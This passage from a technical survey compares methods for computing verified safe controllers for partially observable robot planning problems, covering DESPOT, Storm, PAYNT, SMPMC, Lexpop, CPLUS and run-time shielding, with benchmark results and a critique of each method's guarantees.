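A related theorem bounds how far a policy's real value can fall below its average in the sampled scenarios. Take a problem with four actions and three observations, a policy with ten decision points, and Ye and colleagues' usual settings of 500 scenarios and a depth of 90. At 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the policy earns the maximum possible reward in every scenario. With 5,000 scenarios, it guarantees about 55% of the maximum. DESPOT often does much better in practice than the theorem guarantees, but an engineer couldn't base a safety case on the theorem at these settings.

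Both planners also maximise expected reward, so, like the ACAS X table, they can accept a small risk of collision. In most of these experiments, the planners discounted later rewards by 5% per step, so a crash 90 steps ahead counted about 1% as much as an immediate one.

### Missing a rare crash

If an action leads to a crash with probability p, the probability that none of n independent scenarios includes the crash is (1 − p)^n. The relevant n can be much smaller than the number of scenarios the planner drew, because scenarios with different observations follow different branches of the tree.

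| Crash probability | Missed by all 500 scenarios | Missed by ten scenarios in one branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 99.9% |

Ye and colleagues produced this kind of failure with a common risk. In their test problem, an adventurer can drive across rough ground towards a treasure, but each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, so the best policy is to stay put. When the sensor had two possible readings, DESPOT without its penalty for large policies always stayed put. With 50 possible readings, each branch had only a handful of scenarios left, and the planner drove about half the time. Adding the penalty corrected this and raised the average score from −6.06 to the optimal 0.

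A planner that misses a hazard at one step may sample it at the next, because it draws new scenarios each time. This helps if the hazard becomes more likely as the robot approaches it and the robot still has time to stop. POMCP runs many more simulations, but they all start from its particles, so if no particle includes a child behind a parked van, no simulation will either. A shield can block some dangerous actions at run time, but only if its model includes the danger.

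### How Storm explores beliefs

Storm treats each belief as a state of a new MDP. This belief MDP is fully observable, because the controller can always calculate its own belief, but it is often infinite. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) gives an example of an infinite belief MDP using a POMDP with three states, two of which look the same. Action α moves the system from the first of these to the second with probability 1/2. Action β earns a reward of 1 in the second state and nothing in the first. The more times the controller repeats α, the more likely β is to earn the reward, and each repetition produces a new belief. Using α n times before switching to β earns 1 − (1/2)^n on average.

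Storm explores a finite number of beliefs and cuts off the rest, assuming that the controller follows some fixed policy from each cut-off onwards. It computes the value of that policy once for each ordinary state and weights the results by the belief. In the example, if Storm cuts off after two uses of α, the probability of being in the second state is 3/4. If the fixed policy always chooses β, the value at the cut-off is 0.75. A real policy achieves this value, so it is a sound lower bound on the optimal value. Exploring ten uses of α raises the bound to 0.999.

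A better fixed policy gives a better bound for the same amount of exploration. Storm can also replace an unexplored belief with a similar one it has already explored, and subtract enough value to keep the bound valid. Bork and colleagues used these techniques on POMDPs with tens of thousands of states. Most of their lower bounds were less than 10% away from upper bounds computed by an earlier algorithm.

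The explored beliefs can serve as the memory nodes of a finite-state controller. The robot can run this controller without calculating beliefs, but the controller may be very large.

### How PAYNT searches for controllers

PAYNT never explores beliefs. It searches finite-state controllers directly, in order of their number of memory nodes. Since a controller specifies an action and a next node for each combination of node and observation, the number of possible controllers is

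(actions × nodes)^(nodes × observations)

The table applies this to a robot with four actions and three observations, and shows how long checking all the controllers would take at a million per second.

| Memory nodes | Controllers | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Less than a millisecond |
| 2 | 262,144 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 5.2 billion | 86 minutes |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 9 years |
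| 5 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 1 million years |

*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) defines controllers so that the next node can also depend on the next observation. This increases the number of two-node controllers to as many as a billion.

PAYNT avoids checking most controllers individually. To assess a family of controllers, it builds one MDP in which each state allows any action that some member of the family would choose there. The best policy for this MDP may do things that no single controller could, such as going up in one grey cell and right in another that looks the same. Its value is therefore at least as high as that of every controller in the family. If this value is lower than that of the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the whole family after one check. Otherwise it splits the family and checks the parts.

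One of Andriushchenko and colleagues' examples had about 20 billion candidate controllers with three nodes. PAYNT needed 545 model-checking runs. It found the best controller after 105 and used the other 440 to prove that no three-node controller was better. Such a proof does not rule out a better controller with four nodes.

### Combining Storm and PAYNT

Storm and PAYNT work well on different problems. The example that took PAYNT 545 runs has only nine reachable beliefs, so Storm solves it easily. In another small example, the best policy always repeats the same action and reaches the target in four steps on average. PAYNT found it in under a second. Because this example has infinitely many beliefs, Storm stopped exploring after 1,000 and returned a controller that needed about 4.1 steps.

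Andriushchenko and colleagues alternated between the two tools. Storm uses PAYNT's controllers as the fixed policies at its cut-offs, and PAYNT uses Storm's controllers to determine which actions to try first and where memory is useful. In the example with 20 billion candidates, using Storm's controller reduced the number of model-checking runs by a factor of ten.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also designed a larger problem to show the benefit of combining the tools. Neither tool could solve it alone within 15 minutes. The goal was to minimise the average number of steps to a target. Storm's controller needed 18,870 steps and PAYNT's needed 8,223. When Storm used PAYNT's controller at its cut-offs, the figure fell to 6,471. After further exchanges, the combined tool found the optimal controller, which needed 4,805. Across their wider set of benchmarks, the improvement in value was at most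 40%, and some controllers were up to a hundred times smaller.

### SMPMC: searching with a satisfiability solver

*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents SMPMC, a method that searches for a controller using Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical constraints. Z3 fixes the controller's choices one by one, and Storm checks whether the remaining choices could still lead to a good enough controller. If they can't, Z3 records the conflict and backtracks.

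Heck and colleagues explain this with a beetle on a grid of coloured tiles. The beetle must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. With four colours and four directions, there are 256 possible policies. Z3 picks north on yellow, south on red and west on blue, and Storm shows that the beetle then can't reach its target, whatever it does on the fourth colour. Storm also shows that the choice for red makes no difference. Z3 can therefore rule out every policy that combines north on yellow with west on blue, which removes 16 policies instead of four.

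The solver also accepts extra requirements. An engineer can ask for a policy that fits into a small decision tree, or for one policy that works in several environments when the robot can't tell which one it is in. Heck and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per benchmark on one processor core:

| Task | Benchmarks | Solved by SMPMC | Solved by PAYNT's best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a policy | 106 | 88 | 86 |
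| Find a policy with extra constraints | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Find one policy for several environments | 82 | 43 | 43 |
| Find one constrained policy for several environments | 112 | 77 | Not supported |

SMPMC solved 262 of the 372 benchmarks. These included POMDPs and related problems, and for many of them the correct answer was that no suitable policy existed. SMPMC's clear advantage is in the last row, where the only other available method solved 24. It is about as good as PAYNT on the basic task, but each tool solved some benchmarks that no other tool did, so an engineer with a difficult problem would do well to try both.

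In one benchmark with several environments, a robot must collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are. An earlier method had failed to find a policy that works for every arrangement, although its developers knew that one existed. SMPMC found one that fits into a decision tree with five nodes. The robot slips left 10% of the time, and the policy uses these slips to move it in a spiral across the grid until it has visited every cell.

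### Controllers extracted from neural networks

A neural network can learn a policy from simulations, even when there are too many beliefs or controllers to search. But it is hard to prove anything about this policy, because a network with memory stores its past as continuous numbers. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training a network and then replacing it with a small finite-state controller.

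The tool Lexpop first trains a neural network by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator. It then records what the network does in many simulated runs and looks for a finite-state controller that behaves similarly. One extraction method merges histories after which the network acts in statistically similar ways. The other trains a second network whose memory has a fixed number of nodes, so the user can choose the size of the controller. Storm then computes the controller's value on the full model, so the guarantee holds even if the controller imitates the network poorly.

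Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with the combination of Storm and PAYNT, now called SAYNT, and gave each about 30 minutes. The Lexpop figures below are for the second extraction method, averaged over ten runs without the best and worst results. All Lexpop controllers in this comparison had three memory nodes.

| Model | States | SAYNT | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|
| rocks-16 (reward) | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.70 |
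| intercept-16 (success probability) | 130,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 (success probability) | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 (success probability) | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

SAYNT did better on the rocks model, where it benefited from full knowledge of a fairly small problem. On the large models, it mostly returned an initial policy without memory and couldn't improve it in the available time.

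Extraction usually reduces performance slightly. On the drone model, the networks succeeded in about 61% of simulated runs, and the extracted controllers had a success probability of 0.58. However, Hudák and colleagues used sets of 512 simulations, and an estimate from one such set could easily be off by four percentage points. Storm's figure of 0.58 has no sampling error, but it means the extracted controllers fail 42% of the time, so a verified controller isn't necessarily safe. The check also doesn't establish whether a better controller exists.

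Lexpop avoids the search through beliefs or controllers, but Storm still has to build the model of the controller and its environment, which for the drone can have up to 1.56 million states (520,000 × 3). Lexpop therefore can't provide a guarantee for a problem with 10^56 states.

Hudák and colleagues also trained controllers for whole sets of POMDPs, such as 3,200 variants of a smaller drone model. After each round of training, PAYNT finds the variant on which the current controller does worst, and Lexpop adds it to the training set. The resulting controllers succeeded with a probability of about 0.59 on their worst variant, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method that has to process the whole state space at every update. That method was so slow on this model that Hudák and colleagues had to limit it to single-node controllers, but it did better than Lexpop on the two smallest models. When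 Lexpop instead picked training variants at random, training became unstable and the controllers did much worse on variants they hadn't seen.

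## CPLUS: learning a controller from a sampler and checking it

CPLUS (Counterexample-guided Policy Learning Using Sampling), which Chakraborty and colleagues published in May 2026, learns a controller from DESPOT, the planner that samples futures to choose one action at a time. Lexpop extracts its controllers from a trained neural network instead. Before deployment, CPLUS gives DESPOT possible histories and records the action it picks after each one. A learning algorithm generalises from these actions to a finite-state controller, and Storm computes the probability that the controller stays safe. If this probability is above a chosen threshold, CPLUS returns the controller. Otherwise, Storm produces examples of crashes, and CPLUS uses them to choose which histories to give DESPOT next.

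DESPOT's answers may be wrong, so the guarantee comes entirely from Storm's check of the finished controller.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

The learning algorithm is a variant of L*, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1987 to identify an unknown finite automaton through queries. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes the two kinds. A membership query tests whether the automaton accepts a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a complete proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, L* receives a counterexample, a string on which the proposed and unknown automata differ. L* finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in that automaton's size and the length of the longest counterexample.

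A finite-state controller is an automaton that reads observations and outputs actions, so the answer to a membership query is the action that follows a given history. DESPOT can supply that action, but it can't answer an equivalence query because it never computes its whole policy. CPLUS instead uses Storm to check whether the proposed controller meets the safety threshold. A controller that passes may still differ from DESPOT's policy, but this doesn't matter because the robot will run only the controller.

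Black-box checking, an older technique, also combines automata learning with model checking. Engineers learn a model of an existing machine, check the model, and then have to show that the machine behaves like it. CPLUS doesn't need that last step because the learned automaton is itself the controller.

### Learning the grid controller

Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrate CPLUS on a 4 × 3 grid of coloured cells. The robot starts at the left end of a grey row, each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and leaving the grid counts as a crash. The probability of staying safe must exceed 0.7.

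CPLUS records DESPOT's actions in an observation table. Each row stands for the observations so far, and each column for one or more observations that might come next. Each entry lists the actions DESPOT returns as those next observations arrive. The table begins with one row, for no observations yet, and one column for each of the three colours. For grey, DESPOT returns "right". The robot can't start on white or blue, so CPLUS marks those entries as don't-care without running DESPOT.

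Each main row will become a memory node. To find which node comes next, CPLUS also fills in a row for every extension of a main row by one observation. After one grey observation DESPOT again picks "right", so this row matches the first. A table is closed when the row for every extension matches some main row, so that every transition in the controller has a destination. This table is already closed if we ignore the rows for impossible observations. It gives a one-node controller that moves right whenever the observation is grey.

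That controller eventually drives the robot off the grid. To show that it fails, Storm collects the most probable crashing paths until their total probability exceeds the allowed 0.3. One path is enough here, because four successful moves to the right have a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

CPLUS then compares the controller with DESPOT along this path. DESPOT picks right, right, right and up, which differs from the controller on the fourth action. They differ because the controller treats the situation after one grey observation as identical to the start. CPLUS uses a technique by Rivest and Schapire to find a part of the path that separates the two situations, and adds that part, here "three greys in a row", as a column. For this column, DESPOT picks right, right, right from the start, but right, right, up after one grey observation.

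The row for one grey observation no longer matches the first row, so CPLUS makes it a main row, fills in the rows for its extensions and repeats the check. The four-node controller that CPLUS eventually finds corresponds to these entries:

| Observations so far | If the next is grey | If the next three are grey |
|---|---|---|
| None | right | right, right, right |
| One grey | right | right, right, up |
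| Two greys | right | right, up, up |
| Three greys | up | up, up, up |

The row for four greys matches the row for three if a don't-care mark can match any action. The table is then closed, and its four rows give a controller that moves right three times, then up whenever it sees grey and down whenever it sees blue. The controller's safety probability of 0.729 is above the threshold, so Storm accepts it on the second attempt.

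### Why finite memory is enough

CPLUS can only return finite-state controllers. These are enough, because Chakraborty and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if any policy exceeds a safety threshold, some finite-state controller does too.

The proof identifies the beliefs from which some policy is certain to avoid a crash. To guarantee safety, the robot needs to know which states are possible but not how likely each one is. There are finitely many sets of possible states, so a controller with finite memory can track the current set, although it may need exponentially many nodes.

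From any other belief, every policy has at least some fixed chance of crashing within a bounded number of steps. If this chance is 1% in every ten steps, the probability of surviving without reaching a certainly safe belief is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 1,000 steps and about 0.004% over 10,000 steps. So a robot can survive in the long run only by reaching a certainly safe belief.

A policy that is safe with probability above 0.7 must therefore reach such a belief with probability above 0.7. As d grows, the probability of having reached one by step d approaches the probability of ever reaching one, so it exceeds 0.7 at some finite d. The finite-state controller copies the original policy for up to d steps, switching to a certainly safe policy as soon as it can. If it cannot switch within d steps, it may do anything afterwards.

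The theorem doesn't specify how large d is. No algorithm can compute a limit on the controller's size from the POMDP, because checking every controller up to that size would then solve a problem known to be undecidable.

### When CPLUS is certain to finish

The second theorem has two parts. First, every controller CPLUS returns meets the threshold, which follows directly from Storm's check. Second, CPLUS will finish and return a controller if DESPOT's own policy meets the threshold and is regular, meaning that some finite-state controller reproduces it exactly.

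Storm's counterexample is a set of paths whose total crash probability is too high. If DESPOT took the same actions along all of these paths, its policy would crash at least as often and also miss the threshold. A DESPOT policy that meets the threshold must therefore disagree with the controller somewhere on the paths, and each disagreement leads to at least one new main row. A policy with n nodes can produce at most n different rows, so CPLUS must eventually finish. The survey *Model Learning* (2019) gives the same limit of n equivalence queries for L* in general.

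If CPLUS finds no disagreement, it reports failure. This means that DESPOT's policy isn't safe enough, but a better policy may still exist.

It is hard to know in advance whether DESPOT's policy is regular. Because DESPOT samples scenarios at random, it could pick different actions after the same history, so CPLUS stores each answer and reuses it. But DESPOT may also pick different actions after two histories that should lead to the same action, and L* may then add a node to reproduce the difference.

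This probably explains one of the larger controllers in the experiments. In a card game, the player has to work out which of five cards is missing from a deck, and so must remember which cards have appeared. There are 32 possible sets. When CPLUS took its answers from a policy computed by Storm, it found a controller with 31 nodes in 8 seconds. With answers from DESPOT, the controller had 337 nodes and took 545 seconds to find.

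### From safety to discounted reward

DESPOT maximises discounted reward, so CPLUS has to express safety as a reward. A crash gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0. Without discounting, the average reward would equal the negative of the crash probability. Chakraborty and colleagues used DESPOT's default discount factor of 0.95, so a crash at step 50 counts about 8% as much as an immediate one.

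Discounting can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of crashing immediately and is safe afterwards, while the second is safe for 50 steps and then has a 50% chance of crashing. The discounted penalties are 0.10 and about 0.04, so DESPOT would choose the second policy even though it crashes five times as often. Discounting is less of a problem when all failures occur at the same time step, as with a missed deadline, because it then reduces every penalty equally.

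Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the error becomes as small as desired if the discount factor is close enough to 1. The factor would have to be about 0.9998 for a crash at step 50 to keep 99% of its weight. No single factor works for every policy, because a crash can come arbitrarily late. At 0.95, a policy that is certain to crash at step 100 appears 99.4% safe. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their fixed factor as a proof of concept and acknowledge that they did not quantify the resulting error for each problem, and that problems with longer horizons may be more sensitive to it.

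The discount can lead DESPOT to choose a poor policy, so CPLUS may fail on a problem that has a solution. But the discount can't cause CPLUS to return an unsafe controller, because Storm computes the undiscounted probability.

### Results on random grids

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT and with Storm's belief exploration. Each tool had a limit of 600 seconds per problem on a server with 20 processor cores and 251 gigabytes of memory. Storm spent 60 of those seconds exploring beliefs before it analysed them.

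In the first set of problems, a robot moves on a square grid where a random 10% of the cells are holes. It starts in a random safe cell and can't tell the safe cells apart. There were five grids of each size, and the table shows how many each tool solved.

| Grid | CPLUS, threshold 0.2 | CPLUS, threshold 0.5 | PAYNT, threshold 0.5 | Safety probability found by Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
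| 10 × 10 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 20 × 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 |

PAYNT's controllers each had one node and took about a hundredth of a second to find. All safe cells look the same, so a one-node controller must always move in the same direction, which keeps the robot safe only if the walls stop it. CPLUS failed to find this or any other solution on the largest grids at the higher threshold. The discount may be part of the reason, because on a larger grid the robot can travel farther before it falls into a hole.

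Storm explored between 3 million and 18 million beliefs per grid but found no useful policy, because it had no safe policy to follow from the points where it stopped exploring.

### Results on hallways and card games

The other problems mostly need more memory. In the longest hallway problem, the robot has to move right 50 times and then down, which is easy to describe, but the controller needs enough nodes to count the steps. In the card games, one card is either missing from the deck or duplicated. At each step the player draws a random card or guesses the missing or duplicated card, and a wrong guess loses the game.

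These tasks require the robot or player to reach a goal, which CPLUS can't handle without a time limit. CPLUS needs a finite set of finite paths as a counterexample, but a controller that never reaches its goal may fail only over an infinite run. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore gave the robot at most 100 steps to reach its goal in the hallways. Any controller that reaches the goal in time also satisfies the original task. Eight of the 22 card games had a limit of two steps per card. In the other 14, the player had a 0.05 probability of being forced to guess at each step.

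| Problem | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm's policy | PAYNT | Storm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 50 moves right | 0.99 | 53 nodes, 139 s | 53 nodes, 23 s | None found | 1.00, 156 beliefs |
| Five cards, one missing | 0.5 | 118 nodes, 45 s | 47 nodes, 16 s | None found | 0.85, 919 beliefs |
| Four cards, one duplicated | 0.5 | 356 nodes, 225 s | 108 nodes, 184 s | None found | 0.56, 2,526 beliefs |
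| Five cards, one duplicated | 0.5 | None found | None found | None found | 0.51, 19,603 beliefs |
| Eight cards, one duplicated, no time limit | 0.2 | 68 nodes, 149 s | 68 nodes, 141 s | None found | 0.25, 9.2 million beliefs |
| Rover that must refuel | 0.5 | 3 nodes, 5 s | 3 nodes, 1.5 s | 1 node, 0.07 s | 0.72, 26 million beliefs |

The game with five cards and one duplicate has only 356 states, yet CPLUS failed with both sources of answers. The best success probability Storm found was 0.51, so a controller needed to be almost as good as Storm's policy to pass. Lowering the threshold can make a problem much easier. In the game with five cards, one missing card and no time limit, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced CPLUS's time with DESPOT from 545 seconds to 28, and the controller from 337 nodes to 40.

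The times for CPLUS with Storm's policy are hard to compare with Storm's own. On the refuelling problem, CPLUS took 1.5 seconds and Storm took 289. Either CPLUS must have used a much shorter exploration, or its time excludes computing Storm's policy.

### What CPLUS adds to Storm and PAYNT

Storm or PAYNT met every threshold that CPLUS met. PAYNT did so on the random grids, and Storm did so on the other problems, including those reported only in the paper's appendix. In two of the games with a duplicated card, only Storm exceeded the threshold of 0.5.

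CPLUS's clearest benefit is that it finds compact, verified controllers for problems where PAYNT finds none. In the game with eight cards, Storm's policy covers 9.2 million beliefs, while CPLUS's controller has 68 nodes and handles 21 possible observations, so it fits in a table of 1,428 entries. A table this small is easier to store and inspect, and a robot can update its memory node with a single lookup. CPLUS with DESPOT took about as long as Storm and didn't need Storm's policy. However, Storm's policy wins with probability 0.25, while CPLUS only had to verify that its controller wins with probability above 0.2.

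Chakraborty and colleagues recommend CPLUS as part of a portfolio, in which an engineer tries several methods on the same problem. This is sensible because no algorithm can solve every POMDP, and the tools failed on different problems. Storm found nothing useful on the random grids, and PAYNT failed when the controller needed many nodes. CPLUS with DESPOT solved all three hallway problems and, at the lower threshold, all 20 grids, so it was more versatile than either. But on the published problems, Storm and PAYNT together would have been enough for an engineer who needed only a safe policy.

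The experiments also left out some strong competitors. Chakraborty and colleagues ran Storm and PAYNT separately but did not test the combination now called SAYNT, which might well have helped on the random grids, where PAYNT had good controllers and Storm did not. They did not test Lexpop either, which Hudák and colleagues used on models with up to 520,000 states, while the largest grid in the CPLUS experiments has 400 cells.

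### Many possible observations

L* slows down as the number of possible observations grows. *DroidStar* (2017), which uses L* to learn how Android components behave, gives an upper bound on membership queries that grows with the square of the number of inputs. The growth is quadratic because every main row of the observation table needs an extension for each observation, and the table also starts with one column for each observation.

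A rover problem in the CPLUS experiments has 66 observations, and its controller has 12 nodes. The table for this controller needs about 800 rows and at least 66 columns, which makes more than 52,000 entries. The hallway controller has 53 nodes, but its table needs only about 850 entries because there are only four observations. CPLUS can fill in many entries without DESPOT because they stand for impossible histories, and it solved the rover problem in 33 seconds. But one of the models that Hudák and colleagues used has 158,000 observations, so even a three-node controller for it would need a table with about 75 billion entries.

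Chakraborty and colleagues say that their results already show this weakness. In the time-limited games with a duplicated card, the number of observations rises from 8 to 14 as the deck grows from two cards to five. CPLUS with DESPOT took 2, 12 and 225 seconds on the first three games and failed on the fourth. But larger decks also require more memory, and Storm's success probability falls from 0.74 to 0.51, closer to the threshold, so the games don't show how much of the slowdown comes from the added observations. Chakraborty and colleagues plan to try symbolic automata learning, which can treat many observations as a group.

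### Learning from Storm's policies

CPLUS developed from a simpler use of L*. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) used L* to compress policies that Storm had already computed. Membership queries look up an action in Storm's policy. Equivalence queries compare the controller with that policy, using one history for each belief. L* therefore continues until the controller reproduces Storm's policy, even if an earlier version was already safe enough.

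In one case, this reduced 4,517 beliefs to 12 nodes. More than 80% of the learned controllers had fewer than ten nodes, and learning took well under a second on most problems. This method is the most relevant comparison for CPLUS, because CPLUS's main advantage over Storm is a smaller controller, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not include it in their experiments.

The controller can also outperform the policy it copies. Storm's policy has no ordinary action to copy where Storm stopped exploring, so Bork and colleagues tried two ways of filling these gaps. One picks an action at random, in proportion to how often the controller already chooses it for the same observation. The other allows any action and merges as many nodes as possible.

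On a refuelling problem with 6,834 states, both methods raised the success probability from 0.14 to 0.23, while PAYNT found no controller within an hour. On a small grid, the first method raised the success probability from 0.80 to 0.93, but the second lowered it to 0.71. Bork and colleagues recommend trying all the versions and keeping the best, which takes little extra time. Learning did not finish within an hour on a drone problem with 1,226 states and 384 observations. PAYNT found a one-node controller for this problem in 2,250 seconds, with a success probability of 0.87.

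Compression works best when Storm's policy is already good. On the random grids, where Storm found nothing useful, CPLUS could still get answers from DESPOT. It also queries DESPOT only about the histories it needs, whereas Storm has to compute a whole policy first. But the 2024 method doesn't need a threshold, so an engineer can use it without knowing in advance what safety probability is achievable.

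### Earlier work with neural networks

Carr, Jansen and colleagues had already used a model checker's counterexamples to improve a learned policy in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). They trained a network, extracted a policy from it and checked that policy. If it failed, they identified the decisions that led to the failure, improved them locally and retrained the network on the result.

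Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extracted controllers whose number of memory nodes could grow. When a controller failed, they checked how evenly it spread probability over the available actions at the critical points. An even spread suggested the network had not learned what to do there, so they trained it further. If the controller clearly favoured one action, they gave it more memory nodes. They report results on POMDPs with up to millions of states.

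The 2021 method checks the extracted controller in every round, so a controller that passes has the same kind of guarantee as one from CPLUS. Chakraborty and colleagues write that methods of this kind provide no formal guarantees, which is true of the neural network but not of a controller that passes the check. The 2021 method has no equivalent of CPLUS's second theorem. Its developers state that it may never find a suitable controller, and they give no condition under which it must succeed.

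## Shields that block unsafe actions at run time

CPLUS proves that a whole controller is safe, so the controller has to be small enough for Storm to check. That rules out large neural networks, and planners like POMCP that never compute their whole policy. Shielding requires a narrower proof, so it can be used with both. Before deployment, a program works out which actions are safe in each situation. At run time, the planner or network chooses among the safe actions and the shield blocks the others. The proof covers only the safety specification, and how well the machine does its job still depends on the planner or network.

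In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards by trial and error. They adapted an earlier technique for enforcing safety rules on a running system. A learner usually has to crash before it can learn to avoid crashing, but a shield keeps it safe during and after training, provided the model is correct.

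### Building a shield for a small grid

Suppose a robot moves on an icy 3 × 3 grid with holes in the top right and bottom left corners. At each step it must move to a neighbouring cell, and it might then slide one cell further in the same direction unless a wall stops it.

The construction starts with a model of only what matters for safety, here the robot's position and the possible slides. If the robot also has 20 parcels to collect and a battery with 100 levels, a full model has about 944 million states, but the safety model still has nine. The safety model has to include which slides are possible, but not their probabilities.

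The program then computes the winning region, the set of cells from which the robot can avoid the holes forever. It starts with the seven cells that aren't holes and removes any cell from which every move might leave the set. From the top left corner, the robot could slide into one hole if it moves right and into the other if it moves down. The program therefore removes this corner, even though the robot can stand there safely, and removes the bottom right corner for the same reason. The next pass removes nothing.

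Finally, the program lists the moves from each remaining cell that are certain to stay in the region:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Outside the region | Down | Hole |
| Middle | Right | Any direction | Left |
| Bottom | Hole | Up | Outside the region |

Every allowed move leads to another cell in the region, and every cell in the region has at least one allowed move, so the robot never falls and never runs out of allowed moves. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then lead to a violation that no later action can rule out.

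A shield can also enforce rules that span several steps. In one example, a 100-litre hot water tank must never overflow or run dry. Whenever the controller opens or closes the inlet valve, it must keep that setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum inflow could add six litres before the valve can close again. The program that builds the shield solves a game with 602 states for this tank.

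A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or let it choose any action and replace the unsafe ones. Replacement works even with a policy that was trained without a shield. But if the learner receives the replacement action's reward for its own unsafe choice, training doesn't discourage that choice, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### Four shields for POMCP

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added shields to POMCP, which chooses actions by simulating futures from sampled states. The robot doesn't know its true state, so the winning region consists of sets of possible states. A set belongs to the region if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and an unsafe state with probability 0, whichever state in the set is the true one.

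In one example, a robot crosses a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms. Each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. After one move east from the top left corner, it could be in the second or third column. With another move east, it could hit an obstacle in the fifth column, so the shield blocks that move. Without a shield, POMCP produced a run in which the robot hit this obstacle.

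Sheng and colleagues computed the winning region in two ways. For a centralised shield, they used the whole model at once. For a factored shield, they split the model into parts, such as rooms, and worked backwards from the room that contains the goal. At each step, the places from which the robot can safely reach the goal became goals for the neighbouring rooms.

They also tried two ways of using the region. Prior pruning removes the unsafe actions once, before each search begins. On-the-fly backtracking also checks the actions inside the simulated futures. The two choices together give four shields.

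The table compares POMCP without a shield and with the two factored shields. Reaching the goal adds 1,000 points and a normal move subtracts 1. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Problem | States | Unsafe visits, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, prior pruning | Score, on-the-fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling, 9 × 9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 |
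| Refuelling, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rock sampling, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

With the shields, the robot never entered an unsafe state. The 192 unsafe visits recorded without shields in the larger refuelling problem probably came from fewer accidents, because a robot that empties its battery early is stranded, and each further step seems to count as another visit.

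Sheng and colleagues call the effect on planning time negligible, which is fair for only some problems. On the refuelling problems, on-the-fly backtracking even made planning faster, because POMCP had fewer branches to explore. But on the 9 × 9 obstacle grid, the centralised version of on-the-fly backtracking increased the time per step from 0.13 to 0.32 seconds, which might be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

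The program could not compute the centralised shield's winning region within an hour for the larger refuelling problem, which has only 1,081 states, because the number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states. Factoring avoided this and worked on the rock-sampling model, which has 1.2 million states and 18 million transitions, but it can miss safe options. If the only safe way out of a room leads back through the previous one, the factored computation may wrongly mark the robot's position as having no safe way out.

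The negative scores show that a shield can keep a robot safe without getting it to the goal. The winning region guarantees that a route to the goal always exists, but the planner still has to take it. With prior pruning, POMCP evaluates the allowed actions partly through simulations that include unsafe moves, so its estimates can be badly wrong. On-the-fly backtracking mostly fixes this, although its score of 540 on the rock-sampling problem suggests that the robot still failed to reach the goal in some runs.

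The safety guarantee also has a gap, because the shield checks only the states among POMCP's particles. Sheng and colleagues began with 10,000 particles but acknowledge that these may still miss an unsafe state. A separate program can close the gap by tracking every possible state. This requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

### Rules written by experts

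*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) describes a shield for POMCP that doesn't require computing a winning region. An expert writes a rule with unspecified thresholds, such as "drive fast only if the probability that the path is clear is at least x", and may require x to be at least 0.9. The solver Z3 chooses the value of x that best matches POMCP's decisions in earlier runs. Because the rule is only approximate, the shield also accepts beliefs that narrowly fail to satisfy it.

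They tested the shield by giving POMCP wrong settings for how much it explores. In a game where the player opens one of two doors, with a treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other, the worst setting reduced the average score from 3.70 to −4.17. The shield restored the score to 3.70, even though Z3 had fitted the rule to runs that contained the mistakes. In a second test, a mobile robot had to drive quickly along a cluttered path. With the correct exploration setting, the shield changed only seven of about 3,500 decisions and raised the average score from 24.7 to 26.0.

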